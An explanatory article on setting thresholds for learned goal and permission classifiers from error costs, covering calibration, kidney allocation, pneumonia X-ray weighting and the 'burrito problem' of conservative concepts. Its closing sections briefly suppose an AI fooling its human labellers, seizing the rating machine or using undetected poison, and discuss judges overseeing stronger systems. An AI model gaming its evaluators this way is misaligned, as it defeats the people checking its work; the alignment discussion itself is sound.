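# Setting the threshold of learned goal and prohibition classifiers by the costs of their errors

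## The threshold rule and what it requires

Many AI systems learn what they should achieve, or which actions they may take, from labelled examples rather than from a written definition. A *goal classifier* is a learned rule that sorts outcomes into those that meet the system's goal and those that do not. A robot that keeps a kitchen clean might learn one from photographs that people have sorted into clean and dirty kitchens. A *permission classifier* is a learned rule that sorts actions into permitted and prohibited. A program that tidies a user's files might learn one from the deletions the user has approved or refused.

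Both kinds of classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false inclusion* accepts something that should be rejected. For example, the robot's classifier accepts a kitchen with the crumbs under the rug, or the file program deletes the only copy of a tax return. A *false exclusion* rejects something that should be accepted. The robot keeps scrubbing a clean kitchen because none of the photographs showed a marble worktop, or the file program leaves an obvious duplicate in place. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives, but which is which depends on the answer chosen as positive. In a security tool that treats "block" as positive, a false inclusion is a false negative.

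Most of the difficulty lies in *novel cases*, which differ from the training examples in ways that leave it unclear whether they belong to the category. A kitchen from which the robot has thrown out all the crockery is, in a sense, very clean, and the training photographs may contain nothing that rules it out. For such a case, a classifier can give at most a probability that it belongs. Someone must still decide how high that probability has to be before the system treats the case as included. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, derives this threshold from the costs of wrongly including a case and of wrongly excluding one.

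### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the case is a true instance, C_FI the cost of a false inclusion and C_FE the cost of a false exclusion. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Including the case is a mistake only if it is not a true instance, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of including it is (1 − p) × C_FI. Excluding it is a mistake only if it is a true instance, so the expected cost of excluding it is p × C_FE. Including is at least as good when

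(1 − p) × C_FI ≤ p × C_FE,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ C_FI / (C_FI + C_FE).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is the same whether one counts both in dollars or in hours of work. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives the same proof in a few lines and calls it a standard result of Bayesian decision theory.

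*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a college deciding whether to offer a student academic support. Supporting a student who would have stayed anyway costs 100, and failing to support one who then drops out costs 1,000. The threshold is 100/(100 + 1,000), so the college should offer support when it estimates the student's chance of dropping out at about 9% or more. Without a stated cost for unnecessary support, the college can't calculate a threshold, however well it estimates the student's risk.

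The rule has several origins. *Predictability and economic value* traces it in weather forecasting to Ångström in 1922, where a typical user must decide whether to act on a forecast of, say, ice on the road. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), Pauker and Kassirer arrived at it independently in medicine. In machine learning the usual reference is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Standard learning algorithms aim to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. Elkan advised training the classifier on the data as they come, rather than changing the proportions of the training examples to reflect the costs, and then applying the threshold set by the costs to its probabilities. Under the rule, it can be rational to act against the more likely answer. For example, a bank may do well to refuse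 a very large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

### When correct decisions are not free

The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing is mostly a bookkeeping convention. In each state of the world (the case is a true instance, or it is not), subtracting each payoff from the better of the two leaves zero for the right decision and a positive loss for the wrong one. These two losses are C_FI and C_FE. The subtraction does not change which choice is best, because it shifts both choices by the same amount within a state. It does require a condition that Elkan calls reasonableness, which is that the wrong decision must cost more than the right one in each state. If the condition fails in only one state, the same choice is best in both states, and the probability is irrelevant.

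Suppose the file program asks the user about doubtful files instead of leaving them alone. A question takes one minute of the user's time whether or not the file is disposable, and a wrong deletion takes ten. For a disposable file, deletion is the better choice and takes none of the user's time, so asking wastes one minute and C_FE is 1. For a file the user needs, asking is the better choice and takes one minute, so deletion wastes nine more and C_FI is 9. The threshold is therefore 0.9, not the 0.909 that comes from using 10 and 1 directly. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, uses this version of the rule for systems that pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer. The difference is trivial here but grows when the two times are close. If a wrong deletion took only two minutes, the threshold would be 0.5, but using 2 and 1 directly would give 0.667.

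Elkan's example of a bookkeeping error is a well-known German credit dataset that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal brings the bank the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The bank loses 4 if it has one customer in each of these four cases, and gains 4 if it has four borrowers who all repay. The difference between these totals should be 8, but the published costs give 6.

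The figures are therefore wrong as a record of gains and losses, but they still give the right decisions, because each is the difference between a payoff and the best payoff in the same state. They put the threshold for lending at 5/6, or 0.833. Double counting does more damage because it changes the threshold. If a bank counts a gain of 1 for each good loan and also a cost of 1 for each good loan refused, it raises C_FE to 2 and lowers its threshold to 0.714.

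### What a cost ratio demands

Write R for the cost ratio, C_FI divided by C_FE. The threshold is then R/(R + 1). The odds at the threshold, meaning the probability that the case is a true instance divided by the probability that it is not, come to exactly R, and so

log(threshold / (1 − threshold)) = log R.

| Cost ratio R | Threshold | Odds at the threshold | Natural logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
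| 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 10 to 1 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 100 to 1 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 to 1 | 6.91 |

When a false positive is less costly than a false negative, the threshold is below one half. Flores and colleagues mention syphilis, where unnecessary treatment is 10 to 100 times less costly than a missed infection. The threshold for treatment is then a probability of infection between 1% and 9%.

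High ratios give thresholds that look almost alike as probabilities. Someone who takes the ratio to be 100 when it is really 1,000 sets the threshold at 0.990 instead of 0.999, a difference of less than one percentage point. In odds, that threshold is 100 to 1 when it should be 1,000 to 1. A case that just clears 0.990 has a 1% chance of causing an error with a loss of 1,000, so including it has an expected loss of 10, while excluding it has an expected loss of about 1.

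The odds also show how much evidence the rule requires. By Bayes' theorem, they equal the odds before looking at the case multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed features are in a true instance than in a false one. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) states the rule in this form. If one in ten files of some kind is disposable and the cost ratio is 1,000, a file's features must be 9,000 times as probable in a disposable file as in a needed one to justify deletion. At a cost ratio of 100, the figure would be 900. Few classifiers have features that discriminate so sharply, so at high cost ratios the rule often makes the system exclude nearly everything unfamiliar.

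### The inputs

The formula treats p as the true probability, which is safe only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the cases it scores at 90% are true instances. Calibration describes groups of cases and guarantees nothing about any one of them. Flores and colleagues point out that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in making decisions if it gives every case the same average probability. A single fixed threshold requires only that cases scored above it have true probabilities above it, and that cases scored below it have true probabilities below it. Errors that leave a case on the correct side of the threshold do not affect the decision.

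Brom measured the cost of poor calibration. The models tested take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. They had to identify what people wanted from short requests to a digital assistant. A wrong automatic action cost as much as ten human reviews. At the theoretical threshold of 0.9, one version of an open model called Laya cost 0.99 of a review per request with its unadjusted probabilities, compared with 1 for sending every request to a person. Rescaling the model's scores by a single number, fitted to labelled data, reduced this to 0.79 at the same threshold. When a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews, the figure was 3.04 before rescaling and 1.28 after, so even the rescaled model did worse than sending every request to a person.

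High cost ratios make this harder in a way that more careful arithmetic cannot fix. They put the threshold out where the data are thin. For an English version of Laya at a ratio of 100, the same rescaling seems to have made matters worse, raising the cost from 0.83 to 1.01, although the difference rests on five wrong acceptances against one among 1,000 requests. A rival commercial model, Jev, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so an answer of 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 up, and a threshold of 0.999 has nothing to act on. (Of 728 Portuguese requests that Jev answered with 1.00, it got 724 right.)

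Brom also calculates how many labelled cases are needed to be 95% sure that the accepted cases reach a given accuracy, if none of the labelled cases turns out wrong. It takes 58 cases for an accuracy of 95%, 298 for 99% and 597 for 99.5%. By the same formula, 99.9% takes 2,994. These accuracies are averages over all accepted cases, and the cases right at the threshold will usually be less accurate.

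The rule also needs the two costs, on a common scale. *Predictability and economic value* notes that this assumes the consequences can be put into numbers and that the person who bears them cares only about the long-run average. Someone who could not survive a single large loss would want a stricter threshold than the average implies, or would have to assign that loss a much higher cost. Using a single threshold for all cases also assumes that the costs are the same in each, which is untrue of card fraud, where the bank loses the amount of the payment.

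Each of these inputs is less reliable in unfamiliar cases. Developers check calibration on cases that resemble the training data, and a good result there may not hold elsewhere. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration worsened on shifted data even where accuracy partly held up. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to give more reliable confidence, improved calibration on unfamiliar sets of questions but still found it a challenge there. In Brom's tests, a threshold was chosen on English requests so that at least 95% of Jev's accepted answers would be right, but it met that standard in only 8 of 51 other language settings. People set the costs by thinking of the errors they expect, so it is less safe to assume that errors have their usual costs in a case unlike any in the training set.

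### Kidney allocation: a grid of cost ratios

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to past records of kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. National rules set the order in which patients are offered kidneys. Some kidneys are refused so many times that they deteriorate on the way down the list, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reached a patient. The organisations that place the organs can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it sooner, but they pass over people with a better claim when they do.

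Here "including" a kidney means keeping it in the normal sequence, and p is the probability that someone accepts it within the first 100 offers. A false inclusion keeps a hard-to-place kidney in that sequence and risks losing it; the team set the cost of this error at 1. A false exclusion removes a kidney that someone would have accepted anyway, at a cost of β. The threshold for p is then 1/(1 + β).

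β expresses how much the fairness of the queue is worth relative to a usable organ, so no record contains its value. The team therefore ran their evaluation at seven values from 0.1 to 9, which lowers the threshold from 0.909 to 0.1. A kidney with a 95% chance of early acceptance stays on the list at all seven, so the choice among them doesn't affect it. The main results use β = 0.5, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 2 and a threshold of 2/3. At that setting, among kidneys below the score at which patients must give special consent, the most accurate model identified 3,300 of 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys. It would also have unnecessarily taken 1,870 of 13,612 easily placed kidneys off the list.

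The models were well calibrated on the test kidneys, with predicted and observed acceptance differing by about one percentage point or less on average. But the team drew training and test kidneys at random from the same pooled years, so they didn't test whether models trained on an earlier period could predict a later one. This makes the result weaker evidence about next year's kidneys, because the share accepted within 100 offers fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025.

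The team did allow for uncertainty about p. They calculated a 99% confidence interval for each group of similar kidneys and let a simple model decide only if the whole interval lay on one side of the threshold. Two such models together decided 93.5% of the test kidneys, and the rest would go to a person or a more complex model. One undecided group, kidneys with good overall scores but some tissue scarring, had an interval from 0.486 to 0.710, which contains the threshold of 2/3. More data could settle this group by narrowing the interval, and a different view of the costs could settle it by moving the threshold. With β below about 0.41, the whole interval would fall under the threshold and the kidneys would leave the sequence, while with β above about 1.06 they would stay.

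## A pneumonia classifier: costs in the training or in the threshold

The costs of misdiagnosing pneumonia are easier to compare than those in kidney allocation, where nobody could say what a fair queue is worth. A doctor who misses a case may leave a dangerous infection untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary X-ray or course of antibiotics. But Steurer, Held and colleagues (2011) note in *A decision aid to rule out pneumonia and reduce unnecessary prescriptions* that doctors who fear missing pneumonia prescribe many needless antibiotics, which adds to antibiotic resistance.

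A pneumonia classifier reads chest X-rays and labels some of them as pneumonia. A false inclusion is a false alarm, and a false exclusion is a missed case of pneumonia. The false exclusion is the more serious error here, whereas for the program that deletes files it was the false inclusion. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the cost ratio is 1/99 and the threshold is 1%.

### Two places for the costs

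A developer can train the classifier without using the costs and then flag every X-ray with a predicted pneumonia probability of at least 1%. Alternatively, the developer can include the costs in the training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels. With log loss, a common choice, an X-ray with the score s has a loss of −log s if the patient has pneumonia and −log(1 − s) if not. To include the costs, the developer multiplies the first expression by a weight w₁ and the second by a weight w₀, with w₁ 99 times as large as w₀.

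For a perfect probability model, both methods lead to the same decisions. Take a group of X-rays that the model cannot tell apart, and let p be the share that show pneumonia. If the model gives them all the score s, their average loss is

−w₁ p log s − w₀ (1 − p) log(1 − s).

This is lowest where w₁ p (1 − s) = w₀ (1 − p) s, which gives

s / (1 − s) = (w₁ / w₀) × p / (1 − p).

With equal weights, the best score is the true probability. Unequal weights multiply the odds by w₁/w₀, so at 99 to 1 a true probability of 1% becomes a score of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted model therefore flags the same X-rays as a threshold of 1% on the unweighted one. *StateComp* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for a different task, in which an AI agent decides which parts of its history it can safely replace with summaries. The rule is that the right threshold for weighted scores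 is w₁C_FI / (w₁C_FI + w₀C_FE).

Real networks can come close to this. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, trained three versions of CheXNeXt, a neural network for chest X-rays, on 112,120 images, giving pneumonia 50%, 90% or 99% of the total weight. The 50% version was calibrated, while the other two gave scores inflated by about as much as the formula predicts. Dividing the weights back out restored the calibration.

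### Counting the costs twice

A developer who applies the costs in both the training and the threshold counts them twice. Suppose a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, so the correct threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Training with weights of 10 to 1 multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by 10. Applying the 9.1% threshold to these weighted scores then flags every patient whose true odds are at least 1 to 100, as if a miss cost 100 times as much as a false alarm. The classifier would flag a patient with a 2% chance of pneumonia, even though the expected cost is 0.98 false alarms for flagging and 0.20 for not flagging.

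This can happen by accident, because developers often use weights to correct for a rare class. Only 1.3% of the X-rays in the CheXNeXt data have a pneumonia label, so its designers gave that class extra weight. Balancing the two classes completely takes a weight of about 76 to 1, which has the same effect on the scores as a cost ratio of 76 to 1. If someone then sets a threshold for costs of 10 to 1, the classifier acts as if a miss were 760 times as costly as a false alarm.

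*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* examines these corrections in logistic regression, a standard method for estimating medical risks. Correcting for an outcome's rarity did not help the models rank patients by risk, and it made them strongly overestimate the risk of that outcome. According to the paper, using such a model could send patients with ovarian tumours to specialised surgery too readily. The paper favours accurate probabilities, to which clinical staff can apply a threshold that suits their own costs of error.

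Developers who want to keep the weights can choose the threshold by trying several on separate labelled data, as Wang and colleagues did. A threshold chosen this way already accounts for the weights' effect on the scores.

### *Misaligned by Design*

The choice between the two methods may matter in practice, because a real model has to learn its probabilities from limited data and the weights may affect what it learns. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a model serves people's goals better if its training includes their costs. In their experiments, including the costs usually made the results worse, whereas Elkan had conjectured that it would make little difference.

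Their first application used the same collection of chest X-rays. They kept the 91,324 images with a single label, either one of fourteen conditions or "no finding", and used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. The model was a 121-layer network that had already been trained on ordinary photographs. Their second application used a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, with 86 million parameters. They applied it to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

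In most of the experiments, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. The team trained one version of the model with these weights and the other without them. They then multiplied each of the second version's probabilities by the weight of its class and rescaled the results to add up to one. With more than two classes there is no single threshold, so the final label was the class with the highest adjusted probability. The team scaled the weights so that both versions started from the same expected loss, and trained each version five times.

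They compared the versions on the weighted loss, which the first version was trained to reduce. They also scored the final labels, weighting each correct label by its class weight. The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Improvement in label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
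| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (dense patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| All X-ray classes, weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss in every row. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five runs weighted after training had a lower loss than the best run weighted during training. For pneumonia, the advantage held after every pass through the training data, so it did not depend on when training stopped. Without adjusted probabilities, the model trained without weights did worse than the one trained with them, so the team still had to apply the costs at some stage.

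The effect on decisions is smaller than the effect on the loss. The 27% reduction for cats was in a loss already close to zero, and it hardly changed the labels. The 5.8% improvement for pneumonia is more substantial but is based on few patients. Pneumonia makes up about 0.3% of the training images, and at that rate the test set would contain only 50 or 60 cases, each with a very large weight.

### Why weights might weaken learning

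Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things the model learns in training: how to tell cases apart and which scores to give them. The weights have the intended effect on the scores, but they also push most scores for the favoured class towards 1. A feature that would sharpen the underlying probability then makes little difference to the loss, so training, which works by reducing the loss, is less likely to pick it up.

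A small calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose half the X-rays in a group show pneumonia, and a certain shadow divides the group into two equal parts with pneumonia rates of 20% and 80%. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, learning to recognise the shadow lowers the average loss by 0.096. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it lowers the loss by only 0.004, because both parts get scores above 0.96 anyway.

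However, at costs of 99 to 1 the classifier should flag both parts, so this distinction doesn't affect the decision. The useful distinctions are around 1%. If a feature splits a group with a 1% rate into parts with rates of 0.2% and 1.8%, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 0.002 with either set of weights, and slightly more with the unequal ones. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Since pneumonia is rare in their data, the two-class version of their account doesn't clearly predict the result they found. It fits the photographs better. In CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common, cats carry about 92% of the total weight, which leaves little for the differences among the other nine classes.

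Another possible explanation is that accidental features of a few pneumonia images had a large influence on the model. The training set contains only roughly 190 of these images, and with the extra weight they account for about 23% of the total. The paper considers a related statistical argument, that unequal weights make estimates less precise when all observations are equally reliable. It objects that the unweighted model should then have done better without any adjustment. This objection is weak, because the unadjusted model's scores don't reflect the weights, so it would do badly on a weighted loss however much it had learned. The paper's appendix makes much the same point. The experiments give stronger support for applying the costs after training than for any one explanation of why this works.

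### How far the result carries

Many goal and permission classifiers have only two classes, and the effect seems to be small for classifiers of this kind. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, trained the X-ray network to separate pneumonia from everything else, with about 400 runs at each of three weights. Training with a lower weight on pneumonia gave a better result whatever weight they used to measure the loss. The difference was statistically significant, but Autor and colleagues call it economically small and suspect that the problem grows with the number of classes.

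In large networks that train for a long time, weights may have almost no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. A network of this size can classify every training image correctly, which leaves no training errors to trade off against each other. Two common techniques, batch normalisation and a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

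A developer who relies on a heavy penalty during training, such as a weight of 100 on false positives, may therefore end up with a classifier that behaves as if the penalty had never been there. Dividing out a weight that no longer affects the scores would shift them too far in the other direction, so the developer needs to check the calibration before correcting for double counting.

For simple models, though, weighting the errors in training can be the better choice. A straight line fitted to curved data must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for decision problems in general. It finds that training directly for the decision is better when no version of the model can match the data, while estimating first and deciding afterwards can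 be better when the model is nearly right. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that estimating first is better when the model can match the data exactly and there is enough data.

*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that weighting helps considerably when two classes are only mildly separated. But it compares the weighted model with an unweighted one that keeps its original decision boundary, and it measures the error on whichever class fares worse. Moving the unweighted model's boundary might have helped as much, so the finding is not necessarily a counterexample.

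It seems sensible to start with an unweighted model and a shifted threshold, provided the model is flexible enough and its probabilities are accurate near the threshold. This also lets a hospital revise the costs it assigns to errors without retraining the model. But none of this evidence covers novel cases. Autor and colleagues leave out changes in the kind of data the model receives, as well as tasks that involve a sequence of decisions.

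### What makes pneumonia an easy case

Even for pneumonia, the ratio of 99 to 1 is an illustration, not a measurement. Geanacopoulos, Rudloff and colleagues (2024), in *Testing and Treatment Thresholds for Pediatric Pneumonia in the Emergency Department*, gave 208 emergency physicians descriptions of children with respiratory symptoms. Half the physicians would order an X-ray once the probability of pneumonia reached 17.6%, or 13.5% after they had seen a prediction model's estimate. By the threshold rule, these probabilities imply that failing to order a needed X-ray is about five or six times as bad as ordering an unnecessary one. Ordering an X-ray is a different decision from reading one, so the figures don't refute the ratio of 99, but they show how much the ratio depends on exactly which decision the experts are judging.

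The threshold also depends on how it is elicited. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, clinicians intuitively put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at 20% to 50%, while explicit calculations put it at 2% to 3%. The intuitive thresholds imply that a missed case is at most four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while the calculated ones imply that it is at least 32 times as bad.

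Still, the experts can argue about a number because they know which errors they are comparing. They have seen missed infections and unnecessary treatments, and can follow what happened to the patients. The X-ray classifier also has a fixed list of fifteen labels and tens of thousands of labelled images on which to check its probabilities. For a goal like a clean kitchen, nobody can list all the outcomes that a robot might bring about. Byrd and Lipton also tested their cat-and-dog networks on images of random noise, and the networks labelled nearly all of them as cats. The weights covered the cost of confusing cats with dogs, but not the cost of a mistake on an image that is neither.

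## The burrito problem: why a heavy penalty does not make a concept narrow

The classifiers for X-rays and cats sorted images that people gave them. A system that uses a goal classifier to decide what to make produces new cases itself, and it may produce one that nobody thought to include in the training examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrated this difficulty in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. In his example, a user shows an AI system five burritos and five other objects, and the system must then make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat.

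A learner normally looks for a simple rule that separates the accepted objects from the rejected ones. If none of the rejected objects was a poisoned burrito, the rule need not exclude poison. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin to the rejected objects might teach the system to avoid botulinum but not ricin, and adding one with ricin might still not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky therefore wants a rule that is both simple and narrow, which he calls a *conservative concept*. It should accept the five burritos and as few other things as possible, while leaving room for a sixth that isn't an exact copy. The hope is that a narrow rule learned from safe burritos will exclude poisoned ones without a list of every poison, which nobody could complete. The rule has to describe the burrito, not its photograph, since a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look the same.

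Yudkowsky also gives a version with numbers. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. The article lists four rules that fit all seven examples.

| Rule | Accepts 7 | Accepts 9 | Accepts 21 | Numbers accepted from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes | No | 9 |
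| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | No | No | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | No | No | 4 |

"Odd numbers" is simple, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which are very unlike the examples. The list of four numbers is as narrow as possible, but it contains no new instances. Yudkowsky treats the list as the least simple of the four concepts. That is debatable with so few examples, because defining "prime" may take more words than listing four numbers. With thousands of examples, the list would clearly be the longest description.

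### A penalty of 100

In the comments under the article, a reader asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that avoids false positives while remaining simple. Yudkowsky replied that people want every classifier to avoid false positives, so the description leaves out how to do it. The training data may be ambiguous in ways that nobody knows about, and in that case they don't contain enough information to work out what people meant. A follow-up comment asked whether existing methods that put avoiding false positives first wouldn't find the narrow boundary anyway. Another reader wrote the idea as a formula:

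loss = 100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on simplicity. A false positive is an object wrongly included in the concept, and with equal numbers of burritos and other objects the formula amounts to a cost ratio of 100. The archived discussion doesn't show the readers' names, but the comment that gives the formula credits the idea to "Eric", apparently the first questioner. The same comment suggests that if conservative concepts are anything more than this formula, the difference must be that they detect ambiguity, as with learners that may say "I don't know".

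In the number example, a heavier penalty does not make the formula select the narrower rule. "Odd numbers" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" both classify all seven numbers correctly, so both error rates are zero, and they stay zero when multiplied by 100 or by a million. The formula can then separate the rules only by complexity, and it selects the simpler one, "odd numbers", which accepts 21 and every larger odd number.

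Now suppose someone adds the number 21 with the answer "no". "Odd numbers" wrongly accepts one of the four numbers with that answer, a false positive rate of 0.25. With λ at 0.5, this adds 12.5 to its loss, so the narrower rule has the lower loss unless it is more than 25 units more complex. With a penalty of 1 instead of 100, that margin would be only 0.25 units. The size of the penalty matters a great deal, but only once the data contain a relevant counterexample.

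The formula would work if "false positive rate" meant the rate among everything the system might make. But nobody can measure that rate without labelling the novel cases, and the lack of those labels is the original problem.

The existing methods the readers had in mind work when the training data contain plenty of errors to penalise. Yih, Goodman and Hulten studied spam filters in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, where throwing away a real message is much worse than letting some spam through. One of their methods gives good mail more weight than spam in training. The other first finds the messages that matter at a low false positive rate, then trains only on those. Both improved the filters substantially. Some spam closely resembles ordinary mail, so a simple filter will make mistakes on its training messages, and the weights can influence which ones it makes. When a rule makes no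 training errors, there are no mistakes for the weights to influence, which is also why the weights stopped mattering in Byrd and Lipton's large networks.

In MIRI's 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a real case of ambiguity that nobody had noticed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about a classifier in his laboratory that learned to identify types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. People had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was telling the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides. A penalty of 100 on false inclusions would have made little difference, because the classifier made hardly any.

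One reader suggested adversarial training, in which developers construct inputs that fool the classifier and add them to the training data with the right labels. This supplies some of the missing counterexamples. Taylor and colleagues object that it requires correct labels for many weird examples, which people may find hard to judge, and that other examples can still fool neural networks trained this way.

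### Keeping several rules in play

In a comment on the burrito problem, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) suggested instead that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito. That thing need not be the most burrito-like under any one definition.

Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.7 to "odd", 0.2 to "odd from 3 to 19" and 0.1 to "prime from 3 to 19". The probability that a number belongs to the category is the total probability of the rules that accept it. With a penalty of 1 for a false exclusion and 100 for a false inclusion, the results are as follows.

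| Number | Probability of belonging | Expected cost of including | Expected cost of excluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 0.7 | 30 | 0.7 |

The threshold is 0.99, so the system accepts only 7 of these three numbers. It would also accept 11 and 17, the other new primes in the range. The cost ratio of 100 had no effect during training, but it works as a threshold because the calculation still includes the narrower rules. A learner that keeps only its top-ranked rule discards the information the threshold depends on.

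A heavy penalty narrows the concept only if the narrower rules keep enough probability. If the system gives 0.995 to "odd", then 21, −1 and 9^999 all score at least 0.995 and pass. To exclude them, the cost ratio would have to be above 199.

A *simplicity prior*, which is a preference, before seeing any data, for rules with short descriptions, tends to produce such a lopsided distribution. In a common version, each additional bit in a rule's description halves its probability. If "odd from 3 to 19" is the only rival to "odd" and takes k more bits to describe, the odds in favour of "odd" are 2 to the power of k. Seven extra bits make them 128 to 1, which is enough for 21 to pass at a cost ratio of 100. A single character of text usually takes eight bits, so adding "from 3 to 19" would probably take more than seven. At 20 extra bits, excluding 21 would take a cost ratio of over a million.

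Caution therefore conflicts with the simplicity prior. The system excludes 21 only if it gives some weight to restrictions that the examples don't require, and each restriction makes a rule longer. But developers can't drop the preference for simplicity, because a learner needs some such preference to generalize beyond its examples. Without it, the system would have no basis for preferring "odd from 3 to 19" to an arbitrary list that included the four accepted numbers.

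The examples can favour the narrower rule, depending on how people choose them. In Yudkowsky's version, someone asks about seven numbers and gets an answer for each. All the rules predict those answers equally well, so the answers don't change the rules' relative probabilities. If the four accepted numbers were instead random draws from the category, they would favour the narrower rule, because four random odd numbers below 100 would all fall between 3 and 19 only about once in 950 attempts. A system that began with a probability of 99.5% on "odd" and 0.5% on "odd from 3 to 19" would then reduce the probability of "odd" to about 17%.

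This doesn't help much with poison. Poisoned burritos are so rare that five randomly chosen burritos would almost certainly all be safe, even if the category included the poisoned ones. The five examples are therefore hardly any evidence that the category excludes them.

Even the score of 1 for the number 7 means only that every rule on the list accepts it. A rule that is not on the list, "odd numbers that are not multiples of 7", also fits all seven answers but excludes 7. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues point out that classifiers that track their uncertainty become uncertain about the right cases only if they have the right variables, and that it is hard to know in advance what those are.

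For a related reason, Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano's approach amounts to conservatism. If the accepted burritos are fresh and the rejected examples include stale ones, the system might push freshness to a strange extreme. Or it might learn to predict how people label burritos, then make an odd object whose appearance makes them completely certain it is a burrito. Yudkowsky granted that a system that could imagine enough hypotheses might be conservative in practice, but thought a more direct method could be easier to engineer for systems not far above human ability.

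### A definition that someone can check

Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two tasks that the burrito problem combines. In the first, people hope the system will extend the concept from its examples to new cases as they intended, which Christiano felt hopeless about. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever some burrito-identifying process would accept, given enough time. People can run this process, so the system only has to predict its result correctly.

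Christiano argued that conservative concepts need no special work if the definition is checkable. The system earns a high reward for making something that passes the check. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, the system can earn the reward by making only things that meet this stricter description. In the number example, somebody would eventually check 21 and reject it, and the penalty would take effect from then on.

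Yudkowsky thought that generalising cautiously from sample burritos was much simpler than building such a check, which would have to recognise every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether the system might seize control of the machine that gives the ratings, or use a poison that its builders didn't know about. Christiano replied that the answer depends on how much more powerful the judge needs to be than the system. If the judge examines only 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computing power on each as the system used to make it, and the total computing power rises by only half. Christiano thought that a modest advantage would probably be enough, but called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for this approach.

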